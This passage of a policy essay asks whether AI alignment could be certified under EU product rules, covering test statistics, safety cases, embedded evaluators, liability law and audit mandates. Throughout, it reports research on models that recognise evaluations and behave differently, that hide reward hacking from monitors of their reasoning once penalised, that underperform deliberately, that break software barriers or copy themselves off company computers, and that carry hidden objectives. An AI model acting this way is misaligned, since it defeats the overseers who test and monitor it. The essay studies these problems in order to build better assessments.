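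Tests written into a harmonised standard would be hard to keep secret, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that people can request copies of harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal. An alignment standard would therefore have to describe how to generate new tests, and each assessor would keep its own tests private. Because these tests would differ somewhat, assessors would need to compare their results on the same model from time to time.

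### What a clean record proves

Nine failures in 43 runs are strong evidence of a problem. It takes far more testing to show that a problem is absent.

Suppose an assessor runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, and that of 0.05 is about −3. So np ≈ 3, and the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

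| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

The bound is only an upper limit on the failure rate. A system with 300,000 clean trials may never fail, but the trials cannot rule out 10,000 failures a day if people use it a billion times a day.

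The recruitment company would need far fewer trials. If its program ranks 100,000 applications a year, 300,000 trials without a failure would rule out more than about one failure a year, and a computer can run that many rankings quickly. Agents that work for hours are much more expensive to test. At €20 per trial, 300,000 trials would cost €6 million, and the three billion needed to rule out more than one failure a day would cost €60 billion.

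The formula also assumes that the assessor notices every failure. If the assessor catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. For example, Anthropic found three of its four break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and found the fourth later in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no other cases of similar severity.

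Software also easily breaks the assumption of independence. Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so if somebody posts a phrase online that makes the model ignore its instructions, thousands of copies may fail on the same day. For a similar reason, 300,000 slight variations on 50 scenarios provide much less evidence than 300,000 different scenarios.

The most important limitation is that the bound holds only for uses like those in the test. If 1% of real uses are of a kind the trials never included, the trials put no bound on the failure rate for those uses. At a billion uses a day, that is ten million uses daily.

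### Models that recognise tests

The difference between test and use matters even more if the system can tell them apart, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The human baseline was 0.92. This suggests that part of the problem is that many tests look artificial, which testers could change.

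*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reports evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as withholding or distorting important information, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, and covert actions became more common when the researchers experimentally reduced this awareness. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

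A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. The researchers used it to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model apparently believed it was being evaluated but did not write this. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's safety argument for the same model. Its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened the company's alignment assessment.

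The AISI incident has led to a similar dispute. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of the evaluation. Both organisations have studied the behaviour closely, so a notified body would be unlikely to settle such a question during a routine assessment.

Evaluation awareness can make the rule of three's bound far too low. Suppose a system misbehaves only when it does not detect a test, and it detects 90% of the trials. Only 30,000 of the 300,000 clean trials then count, and the bound rises from 10,000 failures a day to 100,000. If the system detects every trial, the clean record is compatible with any failure rate. To calculate the bound, an assessor would have to know how many trials the system detected, which nobody can yet measure reliably. Celotex got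 a misleading pass by putting extra boards in its test wall, but evaluation awareness can produce one without anybody cheating.

A model can also behave worse when it treats a situation as a test. In Anthropic's four break-ins, the model's instructions described a simulation, which may have led it to attack more freely. An assessor who knows that a model recognised a test still doesn't know whether it will behave better or worse in real use.

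### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a standard could require assessors to read it for signs of cheating. A mishap at Google shows how this could backfire. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well on a task without really doing it) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

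The run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

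If a model took 1,000 shortcuts both at the start and at the end, an assessor who counted them by reading its reasoning would find 888 at the start and 636 at the end. The assessor would report that cheating had fallen by 28% when it had not fallen.

This was a single small run, so the exact numbers may not carry over to larger models. But certification could easily create the same pressure. A developer whose model fails the assessment will retrain it and apply again, and the model could pass by no longer writing down the incriminating part of its reasoning. Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and cites this run as an example of why. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic has also exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure. A standard could forbid developers to train on an assessor's findings, but this would be hard to enforce, because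 a developer that knows its model failed has to change something.

Written reasoning is also becoming less informative as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

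### Looking inside the model

If researchers could read a model's goals directly from its internal activity, it would matter much less whether the model recognised a test. Reading goals this way is one aim of interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on explaining a model's mechanisms completely. In December 2026 Lindsey explained that the team now prioritises safety work that could produce results within about 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text have proved more practical, and Anthropic is basing some of its working monitors on them. But the team does not yet consider them reliable enough for a primary line of defence.

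*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven co-authors, reports that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. The team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and turned to specific problems where it can measure progress.

Cammarata is less cautious, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence that networks tangle unrelated concepts together. Much of that evidence came from an old image model, InceptionV1, which had almost no understandable neurons in its last layer. With ordinary improvements to the design, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer become easy to interpret. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, the prospects for certification improve a good deal, but an assessor would still have to know how the neurons work together to produce a decision, including in untested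 situations.

Tools that inspect a model's internals could already help an assessor show that a system is misaligned, as they helped Anthropic find unspoken evaluation awareness. If the same tools find no problem, that is much weaker evidence that the system is aligned, because nobody knows how often they miss one.

### Where to set the limit

Even if misalignment could be measured perfectly, a standard would have to say how much is acceptable. Misaligned behaviour ranges from a chatbot that flatters its user to an agent that copies itself off the company's computers. One case in 100,000 might be tolerable for flattery but would not be for self-copying, so a standard would need several classes of severity, with a limit for each. For the worst class, the limit would probably be so low that no practical number of trials could confirm that a system met it.

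The result would also have to remain true after the developer changes the system. In a 2025 study, *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then asked it selected questions unrelated to programming. The retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

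A small, narrow change can have broad, unexpected effects, so an alignment standard would have to require new tests after any further training, including changes the developer planned in advance. Retesting is practical with automated tests that run overnight, but much less so with an investigation that takes experts several months.

### Safety functions around the model

Engineers in other fields have long had to certify things they can't fully test. Functional safety covers equipment that people rely on for protection, such as the emergency stop on a factory press. Its main standard, IEC 61508, has four safety integrity levels. For a function that must work continuously, level 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours on average, and level 4 requires fewer than one per 100 million hours.

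By the rule of three, confirming level 4 through testing alone would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years on one machine. Engineers don't attempt this for software. Instead, IEC 61508 prescribes methods for specifying, writing and checking the code, which become stricter at higher levels. This part of IEC 61508 is therefore a process standard, but one backed by decades of experience. The methods mostly depend on someone being able to trace each safety requirement to particular parts of the program, which isn't possible with the billions of numbers in a trained model. The standard also recommends against using AI to correct faults at levels 2 to 4.

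ISO and IEC have started to adapt these ideas to AI. Their technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing functional safety methods cover the first class. The second class needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. No adequate set of methods is known for the third class, which would probably include a large language model with an open-ended job. The report offers only guidance. The two organisations have been working on a more detailed follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, and ISO has published a separate specification, ISO/PAS 8800, for AI in road vehicles.

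Functional safety is more useful as a guide to system design. Engineers who cannot trust a complicated component often surround it with a simple one they can trust. A factory robot with an unpredictable control program can work near people if a light barrier cuts the power whenever someone comes too close. For a software agent, the equivalent might be a gateway that blocks every payment above €500, or a computer with no internet connection.

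An assessor could test such a barrier today with fairly ordinary methods, without knowing anything about the model's goals. The certificate would cover only the barrier, which would not prevent harm an agent can do with permitted actions, such as hiding a flaw in the software it writes. A software barrier also has to withstand the agent itself, and the one around OpenAI's agents failed to do so.

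### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has long required them for offshore oil platforms, among other things. The operator makes an overall claim, divides it into smaller ones and presents evidence for each, and a reviewer looks for the weakest claim. A safety case suits alignment better than a single test because it can combine test results, internal evidence and barriers.

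Anthropic has published several documents of this kind. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) puts the risk that misaligned actions by its models would substantially contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight main claims. Among other things, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is present in all situations and unknown to the company, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from some other kinds of misalignment. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

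In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions.

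For a standard, why reviewers reach a conclusion matters more than the conclusion itself. *Safety Cases*, a 2024 paper by Clymer and colleagues, distinguishes arguments that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe from arguments that controls would stop it or that it is trustworthy. Inability is the easiest to support, because testers can measure what a model can do, provided that it doesn't deliberately underperform. But inability is not evidence of alignment, and the argument fails once models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

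Safety cases can also turn into paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people responsible for it had largely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and had missed the hazard that probably destroyed it. A standard could guard against this by requiring an independent reviewer and by making the developer specify in advance which findings would defeat each claim. Both rules would be feasible now. They would give the assessor a better argument to judge, but there would still be no pass mark.

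### Narrower properties

Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the field still lacks the prerequisites for safety standards. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. She also considers companies' claims too imprecise for an auditor to verify. She would rather have outside investigators produce more evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can check their conclusions and rival companies can try the same methods.

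This is a strong argument against certifying alignment as a whole at present, but a weaker one against certifying narrower properties that an assessor can define beforehand. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) catalogues risks and countermeasures for general-purpose AI that a committee could draw on. The table gives some candidates for tests.

| Property | Possible test | What a good result could support today |
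|---|---|---|
| Stays within its permissions | Give an agent access that it may not use, and count violations | An upper bound for similar tasks, if the agent doesn't recognise the test |
| Accepts interruption | Stop or redirect the agent at random points in its work | The same, for ordinary interruptions |
| Admits its shortcuts | Set tasks that allow cheating, and compare the agent's account with the logs | A comparison between models |
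| Behaves the same when unobserved | Run matched tasks with and without signs of a test | Weak reassurance, although a difference would be strong evidence of a problem |
| Can be monitored | Plant misbehaviour and count how often the monitors catch it | A detection rate for the kinds of misbehaviour planted |
| Stays behind its barriers | Let skilled hackers and other models attack the barriers | An ordinary security certificate for the barriers |

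Monitorability may be the most promising of these, because a monitor can be useful even if the system is misaligned. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

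Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes one technique that a standard might use. Researchers at the interpretability company found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and built probes, small programs that detect the signal while the model is running. A standard could require such a probe to catch 95% of planted cases. It would also have to prohibit developers from training the model until the probe no longer reacts, because that might repeat Google's result inside the model, where it would be even harder to notice.

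How much protection a 95% detection rate gives depends on how many times an agent must misbehave to do serious damage. If it has to cheat twenty times, and the monitor's misses are independent, it will almost certainly be caught early. If it only needs to copy itself to an outside computer once, it has a one in twenty chance of going undetected.

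## What would a certificate justify concluding or doing?

Suppose the Commission one day cites a standard that contains some of these tests, and the recruitment company's program passes them all. An employer who sees the CE mark might conclude that the program is aligned. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The program conforms to the standard.
2. The standard covers alignment.
3. A program that passes the standard's tests was aligned during those tests.
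4. A program that was aligned during the tests stays aligned when nobody is testing it, and in uses that the tests did not include.
5. The program the employer is using is the one the company tested.

If all five are true, the program is aligned. A certificate is good evidence for the first and sometimes for the last. The other three depend on what the standard contains and on how well anyone can test for alignment.

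### Where the inference breaks

A certificate best supports the conclusion that a system meets the requirements it was assessed against. But under internal control the evidence is the provider's own word, and outside auditors can be deceived, as PIP's were for years. The legal presumption of conformity doesn't strengthen the conclusion, because, like the presumption of innocence in criminal courts, it only settles who has to prove a breach.

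No current standard covers alignment, and a future one might cover only part of it. For example, it could test whether an agent stays within its permissions and accepts interruption, but leave out deception. The CE mark looks the same however much a standard covers, so an employer would have to read the standard's annex to find out what it includes.

Passing the tests also doesn't show that the program was aligned during testing. A program may pass because it is too weak to do harm, or because the tests count only the most visible violations.

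The fourth premise conflicts with the design of the Act. Providers and notified bodies assess a system for its intended purpose, whereas alignment by definition includes situations new to the system. If the employer also lets the ranking program negotiate salaries, the assessment has no bearing on how it will negotiate. Even within the intended purpose, a model that can detect tests may behave differently in use.

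Digital fingerprints would make the fifth premise easy to check, but the Act does not require them, and it allows planned changes without a new assessment.

Even a weak test can provide some evidence of alignment. In an invented example, 80 of 100 hiring programs are aligned, and 95% of those (76) pass the test. If 60% of the 20 misaligned programs (12) also pass, 86% of the 88 certified programs are aligned, compared with 80% before testing. If only 5% of the misaligned programs pass, the figure is 99%. The certificate's value therefore depends mostly on how often misaligned programs pass, and nobody can yet estimate that rate reliably.

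### Three findings that are easy to confuse

| Finding | What an assessor would have to show | What it could justify |
|---|---|---|
| Legal compliance | The system meets the Act's requirements | Selling it throughout the EU |
| Acceptable risk for a stated use | The remaining risk is low enough for this use, with these users and safeguards | Using it for that purpose under those conditions |
| Alignment in general | The system reliably pursues what people legitimately intend, including when unobserved or in new situations | Giving it new tasks and wider permissions with less supervision |

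Conformity assessment is meant to establish legal compliance. Under Article 9, it also partly addresses whether risk is acceptable, though the provider usually decides what is acceptable. A system can comply and still be dangerous, so Article 82 lets authorities act against such systems.

Alignment is also neither necessary nor sufficient for acceptable risk. A misaligned agent may be safe enough to check spelling on a computer with no internet connection, and an aligned program for reading lung scans may still miss too many tumours.

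Most buyers need only the finding about their own use of the system. A hospital buying software to detect lung tumours wants to know how often the software misses one and whether the hospital's radiologists catch the misses. It doesn't plan to use the software for anything else. General alignment matters most for agents with broad permissions, and most of those fall outside the Act's high-risk rules.

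### What an alignment certificate could borrow

The best argument for the European route is that it does not rely on a single assessment. Public bodies check the assessors, certificates expire, notified bodies can withdraw them, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Providers must monitor their systems after sale, and authorities can order a recall. This arrangement can work even when much is unknown at the time of sale, provided that somebody notices problems later and can act on them. An alignment certificate could use most of these features, though it would need stricter versions.

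Accreditation would have to test whether assessors can find misalignment, as well as whether they are independent and keep good records. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed. An accreditation body could set would-be assessors a similar exercise. Passing would show only that they can find the kinds of misalignment somebody knows how to plant, but it would be stronger evidence of their ability than a review of their procedures.

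Four or five years is far too long for a certificate to last when developers replace models within months. An alignment certificate should cover one version of a model and perhaps expire after six months, the interval at which the Code of Practice requires updates for the most capable models. Any further training should end the certificate early.

Monitoring in use is probably the most valuable feature to borrow, because it covers real tasks, which tests can only simulate. It would need a rule for what happens when it finds a problem, such as suspending the certificate after one confirmed attempt to disable a monitor. Recall would also be worth borrowing, at least for hosted models.

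The certificate would also need some things that CE marking lacks. The assessor would need to see how the developer trained the model and how the developer's own staff use it, and to list what the assessment left out. The assessor should also be free to answer "we can't tell" instead of granting or refusing a certificate.

### Objections to certifying alignment

*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, argues that audits often examine an organisation's own control systems and produce comfort more than knowledge. An alignment certificate could easily do the same. Because the program is "certified", the employer might stop asking recruiters to review its rejections, and end up worse off than with no certificate. The best reply is that people with no certificate to rely on won't necessarily be sceptical, since many will trust a famous brand. A certificate that names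 the version, the use and the highest failure rate compatible with the tests would be a better basis for trust than a brand. This reply works for a hospital's purchasing department, but not for members of the public, who will see only the mark.

A standard could also lock in testing methods while the science is still young. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. It argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. They also miss dangers that depend on a company's procedures, such as gaps in its monitoring. A committee writing an alignment standard in 2024 would quite possibly have prescribed this kind of test, and developers who followed the standard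 would now have a presumption of conformity. The committee could instead specify what the evidence must show and let assessors choose the method. Such a standard would stay useful for longer, but two assessors could then reach different results on the same model.

Once people have completed a required safety check, they may stop looking for the dangers it was meant to find, as the Nimrod case suggests. Anthropic says that using outside evaluators does not reduce its responsibility for its models. CE marking rules likewise keep manufacturers responsible for their products, but such rules do not make anyone more careful day to day. Assessors can do more to prevent complacency by planting faults and checking whether the developer's staff find them. It is unclear how common such complacency is, because investigators mostly look for it after accidents.

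The most serious objection is that companies and governments will want certificates before the evidence exists. Cotra's view that the field lacks the prerequisites for safety standards supports this objection, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports wider doubts about the science of evaluation and the independence of evaluators. There are already signs of this pressure. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Under the White House timetable, companies must hire auditors a month before their own minimum standards for safety controls are due.

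Supporters of early certification can reply that developers will release their models anyway, and that evaluators learn by evaluating. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, which they would be less likely to do if nobody wanted the results. These are reasons to assess models now, but they don't show that anyone should certify them. An assessor can publish an uncertain finding and explain the doubts, but a customer who sees a certificate will probably not read the explanation.

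### Conformity and liability

A certificate would not protect a provider from most claims for damages. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly covers software and AI systems. An injured person must prove the damage, a defect in the product, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

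Breaking safety rules hurts a manufacturer in court more than following them helps. If a claimant shows that a product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court does not presume that a product that conforms is free of defects. It considers safety requirements along with all the other circumstances, including any recall.

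Suppose the lung software misses a tumour, the patient's treatment starts a year late, and the manufacturer has a valid certificate. The patient can still win in court, for instance by showing that the software overlooks a type of tumour that a hospital could reasonably expect it to find. If the patient has a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The technical file the manufacturer compiled for its certificate could therefore help the patient. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely.

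A manufacturer is not liable if the defect results from complying with legal requirements. This defence probably would not help a manufacturer that followed a harmonised standard, because the standards are voluntary and it could usually have chosen a safer design. The manufacturer can also argue that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. Misalignment that no known method could detect might qualify, so developers would have a stronger defence the less anyone knows about measuring alignment. A certificate would support this defence but not settle it, because the court considers scientific knowledge as a whole, including published evidence that models recognise tests.

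Until the high-risk rules apply, claimants cannot rely on a breach of Articles 8 to 15 to have a defect presumed, though a patient could rely on a breach of medical-device law. The directive also covers only some kinds of harm, mainly death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. A wrongly rejected job applicant would have to rely on discrimination law or national negligence law. In a negligence case, following a standard may help the provider show that it took reasonable care. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive but withdrew it in 2025.

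### Evaluators inside the companies

Other ways of checking AI developers give the assessor different access and authority. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories the two agreed beforehand, and METR may comment on the redactions.

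This is clearly better than earlier terms. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

The first results from inside Anthropic came in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A pass-or-fail certificate would have hidden this disagreement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still freely publish its main conclusions and explain what was missing, so the public knows that it has to trust METR's judgment.

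In November, OpenAI signed agreements that give four assessors narrower access. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the company's controls. They will check whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether it would show in the models' reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Goodfire will study the models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

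Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. NPR (2026), in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, also found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. For example, Apollo Research can publish what it learns in conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

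These assessments come closer to assessing alignment than anything in the conformity procedure, but none of the assessors can stop a release. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners represent a regulator with legal powers. Gyges's overall conclusion goes too far, though, because METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic and called part of its risk report inadequate.

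Funding is also a problem. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially, yet it pays Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

### Audits by law and by promise

Illinois's SB 315 requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

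The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, has stricter rules on independence than the AI Act's usual arrangement. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can also see unredacted documents. But the developer writes the safety framework it must follow, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A developer with a lax framework could therefore pass the audit, much as a company with a poor test plan could satisfy EN 18286.

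An Illinois auditor cannot block a model either. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is very little for companies of this size. The law's reporting duty may be more useful for alignment. In the senate's version, developers must report when a model deceives them outside a test to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

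The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* calls it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms for the companies as "police yourselves". The six signatories have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

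| Arrangement | Who judges | Access | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, with a notified body | An assessor the provider normally chooses | Documents and data, more tests if needed, the model itself as a last resort | Can refuse or withdraw a certificate |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | METR and others | Similar to an employee's for METR, less for the others | None, but METR can publish |
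| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Four organisations OpenAI chose | Agreed separately for each assessment | None, but they can publish within limits |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires | Whatever the audit reasonably requires | None, though the state can seek penalties |
| White House accord | An auditor the company hires | Not specified in the published deadlines | None in the published deadlines |

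The notified body is the only assessor in the table that can refuse anything, but it will usually know much less about the system it assesses than METR knows about Anthropic's models.

### Proposals for stronger assessors

Several published proposals try to give assessors both knowledge and authority. One of them, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. The lowest level is a time-limited audit of particular systems. At the highest, verification is continuous and should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. A certificate could state its level, so that a buyer could tell a brief review from a deep one. However, the levels measure how thorough the audit was, and even a thorough audit can fail to establish whether a model is aligned if nobody understands the model.

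*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes that governments set the required outcomes, license private regulators, and require companies to buy regulation from one of them. The government could revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients caused too much harm, which would give regulators a reason to be strict that notified bodies don't get from their customers. However, companies could still choose the most lenient regulator, and the government would have to measure the outcomes. If the harm is a rare catastrophe, the government might not learn that a regulator was too lenient until after it had happened.

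Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes voluntary certification by government-authorised private bodies. Certified developers would be protected from liability when customers misuse their models. Many companies would probably sign up, but if a certificate was mistaken, the people harmed would bear the losses instead of the developer. Under the EU's liability directive, victims can still sue a certified manufacturer, which seems safer while assessors cannot tell how often a misaligned model would pass.
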